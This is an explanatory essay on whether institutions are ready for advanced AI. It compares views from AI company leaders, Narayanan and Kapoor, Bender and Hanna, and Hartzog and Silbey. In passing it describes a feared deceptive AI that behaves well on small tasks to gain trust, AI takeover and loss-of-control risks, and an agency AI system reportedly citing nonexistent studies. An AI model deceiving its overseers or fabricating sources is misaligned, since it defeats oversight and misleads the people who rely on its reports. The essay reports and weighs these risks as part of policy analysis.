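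Amodei considers stopping AI development, or even slowing it much, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would carry on, and if they stopped too, authoritarian countries would continue. He would settle for denying China chips for a few years and using some of the resulting lead to develop AI more carefully.

By June 2026, Amodei wanted much tougher rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the most capable models were a real danger to computer security, and that laws requiring openness were no longer enough. He proposed regulating such models like aircraft. Independent experts would test each one for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block any that failed.

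Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026), share much of his concern but say that he lists areas of society that need "reimagining" without working out what that would take. They want as much ambition in preparing society for AI as in building it. They point out that industrialisation, electrification and the internet each required decades of deliberate investment in new institutions. These precedents suggest that societies can adapt, but if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace, institutions would have to make a comparable change in a few years.

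### Gates, Altman and Brundage

Three other well-known people have said that the world is behind, though they mean rather different things by it. Bill Gates told Reuters in September 2026 that no government was "nearly as deep on this as they have to be", according to The Straits Times' *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026). He had been optimistic about AI until recently. He worried about lost jobs, attacks and addiction to AI companions, none of which requires superintelligence. His foundation also announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI, especially for the poor.

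Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. He added that this could be wrong. AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) led with his call for rules and for an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), that call takes up a couple of sentences at the end. Most of the speech is about putting AI in many hands, releasing it step by step so that society can adjust, and building defences against misuse. Altman said the step-by-step approach had worked "surprisingly well so far".

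He also said that people will probably need superintelligence to help design the institutions that keep access to it fair. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's test, designing these institutions is one of the worst things to put off, since whoever has superintelligence by then may not want to share it.

Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI and led its AGI readiness team. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready, and that "the world is also not ready". He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he treated being on track to be ready in time as a separate question. OpenAI moved his team's members into other groups. Fortune (2024) reported that he had found the company's limits on what he could publish increasingly restrictive. Futurism's *The world is also not ready* quotes him as wanting to influence AI "from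 outside the industry rather than inside".

Brundage disagrees with Amodei about China. He thinks treating AI as a race against autocracies makes companies more likely to cut corners and China more likely to attack Taiwan. He also thinks China has enough chips and expertise to build very capable systems anyway. People who agree that institutions can catch up can therefore want opposite foreign policies.

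### The people giving the warning also build the technology

Altman and Amodei run companies that are trying to build what they warn about, and some of the rules they propose could help those companies. Compulsory testing is a smaller burden for a rich developer than for a new rival. Keeping chips from China holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The forecast that superintelligence is close is also useful to a company raising money to build it.

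Amodei names AI companies as a danger, though he calls this "somewhat awkward" for someone in his position, and he doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control them. Some of his proposals could hurt Anthropic, including a power to block its models and perhaps a special tax on AI companies. The transparency laws he supported exempt smaller firms, which weakens the charge that he wants to keep rivals out. But Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold during a year in which it publicly disagreed with the US government. He offers this as evidence that honesty did not hurt the company, but it also means that the company sacrificed little by being honest. Supporting regulation in general requires even less sacrifice. OpenAI had long said it favoured regulation when it opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Amodei describes his own feelings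 about that bill as mixed.

This objection does little to weaken the claim that institutions are unready. Brundage made the claim while leaving what he called his dream job, and anyone can check whether the law requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

The company leaders' judgement about remedies deserves less trust, especially their claim that nobody can stop. That is the belief the head of an AI company most needs to carry on with a clear conscience. It could still be true, and even the MIRI researchers who want a halt think the United States would gain little by pausing alone. But they propose an agreement with China, which Amodei dismisses in a few lines because he sees no way to enforce it. Elsewhere in the same essay, he calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and says that blocking their sale is simple and extremely effective. Policing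 a treaty is harder than blocking sales, but supporters of a treaty rely on the same bottleneck, and he does not explain why that wouldn't work.

### The growth estimate may be wrong

MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolate from trends that nobody has measured precisely. For example, they estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year. For 2022 to 2024, Forethought gives a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. They acknowledge that bigger training runs seem to be bringing smaller gains, and that good scores on short, well-defined tests do not show that a model can run a research project. They see a roughly even chance that AI research on AI would set off a self-sustaining acceleration. That would require each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row.

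An error in the growth rate would matter less than an error in the date at which AI matches human researchers. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to almost double each year, and they estimate that AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year. If AI matches human researchers ten years later than they expect, institutions have ten more years to prepare.

Physical limits are a more serious difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields need not hold back the average, because mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. This defends their overall figure, but a century of progress in mathematics would not build a drone army or mine an asteroid. Those depend on a second forecast, in which robots build factories that build more robots, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they cannot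 be sure how fast this would happen. The case for preparing quickly is therefore stronger for AI takeover and mass persuasion, which need mostly software, than for space law.

Their main defence is that much of the preparation has few drawbacks even if the explosion never comes. They write that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. This is a good argument for training officials or drafting a treaty on space. It is weaker for export controls and for a power to block new products, which have real drawbacks whether or not the forecast is right.

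For the expensive measures, Amodei proposes starting with light rules and tightening them as evidence arrives. But by June, when he judged the evidence strong enough for binding rules, he feared that policymakers' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology. Waiting for evidence makes mistaken rules less likely, but it also uses up time that institutions need to catch up.

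## The view that institutions can adapt as the technology spreads

Waiting for evidence does less harm if AI takes decades to change society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect that it will. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies because both changed society greatly but gradually, and people stayed in charge of them.

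Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They doubt that AI alone will be much more capable than people using AI, except in a few fields like chess. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people run the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares that a very capable system must also become powerful, and think laws, employers and engineers can prevent that.

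### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products. Diffusion through a whole economy can require new laws, habits and ways of running a company. Society therefore need not change abruptly when invention leaps ahead.

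The electrification of factories shows how long the later stages can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little to raise productivity. The gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Building a product can also be slow, because mistakes in the real world can cause harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades, because each round had to be safe enough for a public road.

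Early figures on chatbots fit the pattern. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about adoption now.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the technology to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most damage, and they want it to. Their main example is a tool made by the health-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In the test data, it was in effect using the doctor's diagnosis to predict the disease, which it could not do for patients who had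 not yet been diagnosed.

A simple formula is easier to check for mistakes like this, which is one reason most software for predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim still uses decades-old statistical methods. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce this caution. But hospitals were already using Epic's tool widely when outside researchers exposed its failings in 2021, so slow diffusion did not protect their patients.

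Newer evidence counts more directly against the prediction that high-stakes fields will keep adopting AI slowly. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than anyone can guard against the risks. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no case of rapid adoption in consequential work, but they considered the rate of adoption key to watch because regulators might be unable to intervene if it became too fast.

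The diffusion argument is also weaker for a company that uses a model in its own research, since the company does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that any system must prove itself on small tasks before people trust it with large ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. This reply is good for clumsy systems but weaker for the deceptive system that MIRI fears, which would deliberately behave well on small tasks to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, and expect AI to get better at detecting deception as well as at deceiving.

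### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience and reject what they call nonproliferation, or attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation includes export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

They argue in part that a model often lacks the information to determine whether it is doing harm. A persuasive email might be an advertisement or phishing, a trick to make someone hand over a password. Refusing to write such emails would make a model useless to honest businesses, but writing them would sometimes help thieves. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email.

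They also think restrictions would have to become harsher over time, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If everyone relied on a few closely guarded models, one leak or flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

Most of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. These include protecting the free press, bringing technical experts into government, requiring reports of failures and protecting whistleblowers. Others are riskier. Open models and strong competition would put AI in the hands of more defenders but would also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this and advise governments to go ahead cautiously while getting better at changing course.

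They do not believe a compromise would work, because containing a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI, while guarding against misuse, which worries them more, would mean spreading control out. They also do not think the matter can be settled by comparing a 10 per cent chance of extinction with a 90 per cent chance, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate either figure. The lack of reliable estimates weakens the numerical case for a ban, but it also leaves a government with little guidance on how cautious to be about open models.

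### How a society adapts to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), describes more exactly what adapting involves. It takes as given which AI abilities exist and who has them, and looks for ways to reduce the damage. The closest comparison is with climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. The OECD estimates that this preparation accounts for 27 per cent of all climate finance.

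The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to send personalised phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to get into the company's computers and sell what is there to a foreign state. The company can help to **avoid** the attack by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the threat of prosecution may deter the criminal. If the emails arrive anyway, the company can **defend** itself with staff training, software that flags suspicious messages and a rule that only a few people may open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

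If the criminal still gets in, the company and the government can try to **remedy** the harm, which means limiting its effects. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones. The government can make it less attractive for engineers to work for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten know-how to use the files.

Because AI keeps changing, Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, put them into practice and start again. They call a society's capacity to keep doing this "resilience". Some adaptation happens by itself, but it usually needs planning. For example, fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past, partly because people learned to be careful and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

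This cycle suits frequent harms that leave most people unhurt, such as fraud, much better than it suits a catastrophe that nobody has time to study. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation alongside restrictions on models, while Narayanan and Kapoor want adaptation to replace most of those restrictions.

### Attackers do not have to wait

Criminals can use a new technology without the years of reorganisation that a hospital may need. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow economic change but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, agreeing that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. They said they base their forecast about jobs on how quickly the technology spreads, but their view of attacks on whether a new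 ability helps attackers more than defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI can favour defenders in computer security. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was rough and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the change to AI to be smooth either.

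On biological attacks, they reply that making a weapon takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. They add that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances whether or not AI is involved. This is sound advice, but the checks only help once they are in place, and the study of DNA suppliers that Amodei cites suggests that they often are not.

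Events in November 2026 tested the claim about computer security. AI was finding huge numbers of flaws for defenders, and Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in a month, nearly 20 times the previous year's figure (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). But some of the fixes caused system failures (Forlini, *'A failure of implementation'*, 2026). Banks and the US National Security Agency reportedly blamed outages on rushed fixes (Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, 2026).

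A few outages may be acceptable if the repairs close holes that attackers would otherwise have used. But AI speeds up finding flaws more than repairing them, because a repair changes a system that many people depend on. Defenders therefore face the organisational delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which attackers mostly avoid. These delays protect workers from sudden unemployment, but they can also leave a small hospital open to attack for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they want much more investment in testing and protecting them.

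They do not oppose every restriction on AI companies. In their terms, a government measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Voluntary testing of models before release is mild by this standard and could give defenders time to prepare. Requiring approval for every release would be far more extraordinary.

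They also doubt that restrictions can gain much more than a few months, because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. They see no AI equivalent of enriched uranium, which bombs require and which made nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable. MIRI's researchers think advanced chips are the equivalent, so they consider a treaty workable.

### The case for relying on existing law

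Some people go further and think heavy regulation is a greater danger than AI. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to experiment with any new technology unless someone can show that it will do serious harm, because rules written to prevent the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied similar reasoning to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He pointed out that hacking a bank or making a biological weapon is already a crime, so the authorities can enforce existing laws and use AI to help. He also warned that large AI companies would exploit public fear to get rules that kept out smaller competitors. Like the company leaders who call for regulation, he has money at stake, since his firm invests in technology companies.

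Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. Most high-risk industries already have strict rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. For example, an aircraft with AI on board has to meet existing safety standards. They also give examples of government overreach. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later withdrew the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

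But they don't think society has to choose between regulation and innovation. The American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries all competed by neglecting safety, and regulation ends such competition. Rules can also help a technology spread. After the US aviation regulator set clear requirements for drones in 2016, many more people registered them.

Criminal law is also a poor defence against the gravest harms. It mostly applies after the harm is done, and punishment will not deter an attacker who expects to die. If an AI system acts against its operators' intentions, there may be no criminal to prosecute.

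President Trump is the most powerful opponent of regulation. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management. (He said "super intelligence", his name for AI of any kind.) He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same wording and cites White House press pool reports.

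Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) uses "globalist" instead of "robust". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also describes the speech as rejecting global rules. The difference matters because a president who opposes only "globalist" regulation could still sign a strict American law.

In the excerpts that the press pool circulated, Trump did not name any rule he wanted to withdraw. Business Standard reported that, days earlier, his own Commerce Department had introduced a new licence requirement for advanced AI chips, covering data centre operators in five countries. The aim was to stop China from using American computing power from abroad. The administration is evidently willing to regulate heavily to hold back a rival.

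### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's view became more urgent during 2026. In November they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that people who take AI's power seriously tend to ignore the obstacles to using it, while people who understand the obstacles often want to keep everything as it is. They want to avoid both mistakes. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, they would look for ways to make trials faster. A technologist might instead expect superintelligence to remove the problem, and a defender of the status quo might only point it out.

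They now call AI "transformative", but they used the same word for electricity in their 2025 essay, so this is a smaller change than it looks. What they ask of institutions has changed more. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. By November 2026 they thought adapting to it would take "dramatic institutional change".

They have also become more interested in whether AI could speed up its own development. In 2025 they thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to jump suddenly, and in 2026 they planned regular tests to find out. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. The year's mathematical proofs are consistent with that, because a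 computer can check a proof, but they also show how much important work can be checked.

Their central claim is still that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI progresses. They also still expect capable models to be widely available and treat alignment as only one of several defences.

### How much of the warning this view accepts

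Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the "most neglected" defence against AI risks. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan described governments' record on it as "underwhelming". In the United States, they blamed procedures and veto points that had accumulated over decades. The federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the argument support.

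Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of the warning that society is unready. Of its five premises, they accept that governments lack some of the abilities they need, and they come close to accepting that governments will not gain them at their normal pace. They insist that resilience takes only normal policymaking, done well, but by their own account the United States has been bad at that for decades. They also warn that governments that do not invest heavily in resilience will end up forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the technology, and whether a superintelligence could make governments' delay fatal.

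The neglect may be easing. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to make society more resilient to AI. The money could pay for a lot of security testing in hospitals, but Kapoor and Narayanan's plan needs new laws and government agencies that share warnings with each other, which the money cannot provide.

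Nobody can yet tell how far any country has adapted to AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI-related harm and how well it could cope and adapt. Several years of such figures would help to show whether institutions are keeping up. Until somebody collects them, the belief that institutions can keep up rests largely on what happened with electricity, computers and the internet.

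## The view that the warning draws attention from present harms

Other critics think the debate about readiness for superintelligence is itself harmful because it draws attention away from people whom AI and its owners are already hurting. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the best-known case for this view in *The AI Con* (2025).

Bender and Hanna's book begins at a US Senate forum on AI in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will kill us all, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. The book contrasts this with two arrests in Detroit. In January 2020, police there arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a theft. The detectives admitted the mistake only when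 Williams held the picture next to his face. Three years later, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent eleven hours in custody after a similar match to footage of a car theft, although the person in the footage was visibly not pregnant.

Bender and Hanna also write about apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and about a system that helped the Israeli army choose many more targets in Gaza. They call talk of p(doom) a "ruse" that leaves people too distracted to notice harms like these.

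The complaint is older than their book. In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* was a reply to it. The complaint returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) answered that he worried more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

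These critics tend to argue that the warning exaggerates what AI can do, takes attention from current victims, and leads to rules that suit large companies. People can accept some of these claims without the others. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to the outsized attention superintelligence gets. X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect the company leaders' motives but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

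### Whether the warning exaggerates AI

Bender and Hanna consider "AI" a marketing term. It covers software that approves loans, sorts photographs or produces text, and they think the shared name makes each seem cleverer than it is. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job*, they call the technology behind chatbots a "parlor trick", because people automatically imagine a mind behind fluent text. They regard warnings of extinction as another kind of advertising. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that boosters and "doomers" both believe AI is imminent and inevitable, and differ only on whether it will solve all our problems or kill us.

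In 2025, the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, made a similar argument in *The AGI Mythology*. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who hold that AI cannot create anything, only compress and remix what people have made.

Evidence from late 2026 counts strongly against this part of the critique. The new proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not have been remixed from an earlier one, because none existed. It could be called a recombination of known mathematics, but so could most proofs by people. Whether the proof is valid also doesn't depend on what readers imagine about its author. Agents that finish a day's skilled programming do more than impress people, whether or not they understand anything.

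Other parts of AI Now's critique have held up better. AI Now complained that the hardest tests of AI measure only the ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions. This fits the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones.

Strong models also don't prove that superintelligence is near or that it would be lethal. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) disputes the argument he says Yudkowsky and Soares's book rests on, that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. Any step in that argument could be wrong even if today's models are excellent.

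Exaggerating AI's abilities can also do harm. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggeration has led people to use AI in war and health care before the technology is ready, and made them more likely to accept its mistakes. This is a good reason to describe AI accurately, but underestimating it is dangerous too. A hospital manager who thinks AI can't do much has little reason to hurry to fix the hospital's software when AI starts finding flaws in it.

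### Whether it takes attention from current victims

The claim about attention does not depend on AI being weak. More accurate facial recognition would have spared Williams, but it would also make it easier for the police to track everyone else. The claim is somewhat weaker if AI is strong, because time spent on a real danger of extinction is not wasted.

The best evidence on whether the warning draws attention from present harms comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

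Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks. Others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics. Depending on the study, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

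The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe, and about as serious if they happened.

In the second study, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests (P = 0.051). The third study, which was larger and partly a check on the first two, found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. This is consistent with a small distraction effect, but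 not with one as large as the drop seen in the second study.

In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes summarized the findings more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The participants were ordinary people on a survey website who read five headlines once, so the experiments cannot show the effects of years of such coverage.

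They show even less about legislators and funders. A survey respondent can worry more about every risk at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend the same afternoon on facial recognition, and a foundation cannot give the same dollar to both. Testing the claim for these groups would require comparing hearings, bills and grants before and after a wave of warnings.

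The evidence about politicians is mostly anecdotal, and it is mixed. Schumer's question is the kind critics fear, but he asked it at the eighth of nine forums. Britain's House of Lords sided with the critics, calling apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In October 2026, a month after the latest round of extinction warnings, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the city's moratorium on data centres. He was speaking at a "People's AI Assembly" that AI Now had helped to organise, according to the news page that carries AI Now Institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026). Alarm about extinction evidently did not prevent this, and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply to the critics, treats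 that as the normal case.

More specifically, AI Now suggests that the prospect of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate on the grounds that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. But Schmidt was making a promise about AGI, and people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone have no reason to accept it.

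Researchers may be easier to distract than voters. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes a speech in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told AI researchers they were having the wrong nightmares. When someone objected that the immediate risks she raised, such as chatbot addiction, were already familiar, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction". Her reply is evidence of only one person's impression, though she is well informed.

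Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages, report that it has not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want governments to prepare for superintelligence also have reason to talk about present harms.

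### Whether it helps large companies write the rules

If the main danger is a future machine that only its makers understand, lawmakers will turn to those makers for advice. OpenAI's head of preparedness and a co-founder of Anthropic both attended Schumer's forum, although civil rights groups did too.

AI Now also thinks that warnings about superintelligence encourage an arms race, because a government that believes in such a powerful machine will want to keep it from China. In AI Now's *Big Tech Enters the War Business*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, calls the companies' talk of national struggle a cover for gaining more power and funding. That talk protects them from what AI Now calls "regulatory friction", because they can present any demand for accountability as a threat to the national interest.

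This claim is also compatible with AI being powerful, since who writes the rules matters even more if the technology is as powerful as the companies say. But the claim depends on which rules the warning leads to. Subsidies and a race with China would suit the companies, whereas MIRI's proposed limits on training would end much of their business. Hanna told KQED that people who worry about doom are not against building AI, which is true of many in the industry but not of the tens of thousands who have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

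Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treating extinction as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. But Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI announced its existence in December 2015. The companies seem to have inherited the warning, though they have certainly made use of it. In its first announcement, which AI Now quotes, OpenAI already said that human-level AI could do enormous good or damage depending on how people built and used it.

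In October 2026, AI Now researcher Boyan Milanov applied the same suspicion to recent failures. He responded to reports of "rogue" AI by pointing out that companies are responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity procedures. Someone who fears loss of control could agree, since a company that neglects ordinary precautions with today's models is unlikely to be ready for more dangerous ones.

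### Whether AI in ordinary use weakens institutions

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026), by two law professors at Boston University, argues that AI already in use is wearing away the expertise, decision-making and human ties that courts, universities, newspapers and public agencies depend on. By contrast, most people who ask whether institutions are ready for AI treat them as fixed until the technology arrives.

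Expertise suffers when software takes over a job, because people learn a job by doing it. An official who succeeds an experienced colleague picks up know-how and adapts it to new conditions, but nobody does this if the successor is software. Hartzog and Silbey point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which moved parts of its approval process to an AI system called Elsa that reportedly cites studies nobody conducted. Only a person who knows the field can catch made-up studies. Even when the system's answers are correct, the people who would once have worked them out get less practice.

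Decision-making suffers when AI hides the reasons for a choice. If an insurer lets AI decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that she owes more money. She can't dispute reasons she hasn't been given, so the insurer misses an objection that might have improved its rules. Automation also removes people who might refuse to comply. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a computer error.

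AI can damage relationships between people even in routine office work. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of people who received "workslop", AI output from a colleague that made more work for them. About half then thought the colleague less creative, capable and reliable, and 42 per cent thought the colleague less trustworthy. Hartzog and Silbey also fear that flattering chatbots will make people less willing to put up with the friction of dealing with each other, which institutions need to settle disagreements.

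These claims are plausible, but they don't justify calling AI a "death sentence" for institutions. Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that research on lost skills is at an early stage and that institutions were fragile before AI. Their main example is DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which used AI to monitor federal employees and combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. A government determined to do that could have done much of it without AI. Hartzog and Silbey also reject a proposal to keep named people accountable for AI's decisions and let staff check its work, arguing that people under pressure to save time and money will not keep it up. But laws and budgets can change those incentives.

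Some of their reasoning relies on AI being weak. They say it can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, which was easier to believe before the proofs of 2026. Gary Marcus admires the paper, but in *How Generative AI is destroying society* he says its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind of AI.

The three mechanisms would mostly persist with better AI, and some could get worse. People stop checking a tool once it is nearly always right. An insurer with a perfectly accurate system would still owe its customers an explanation, and a more charming chatbot would do more to isolate people from each other.

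Narayanan and Kapoor count on AI spreading slowly enough to give institutions time to adapt. But if Hartzog and Silbey are right, its spread also erodes the abilities institutions need to adapt, so delay would not automatically make a society readier. For example, a regulator that let AI do all its safety evaluations for five years might find that nobody on its staff could still judge their quality.

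Hartzog and Silbey want electoral reform, local action by schools and towns, and outright bans on practices such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. The bans would protect people like Robert Williams but would not help the regulator, whose staff would need to keep doing some of the evaluations themselves.

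## How much time and warning institutions will have

A government that cannot test AI models today could, over twenty years, train a generation of specialists, build them laboratories and rewrite its laws based on what they learn. In two years, it might only manage to hire a few specialists. People who agree about how unready institutions are can therefore disagree about how much that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor can recommend ordinary policymaking because they expect AI to change society over decades. Ordinary policymaking would be far too slow for the compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Supporters of a ban have a deadline too, because their treaty would be much harder to enforce once AI could do most AI research.

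### What the measurements show

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them tasks and rates each task by how long it took people to do. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. The model behind the original ChatGPT managed software tasks of about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

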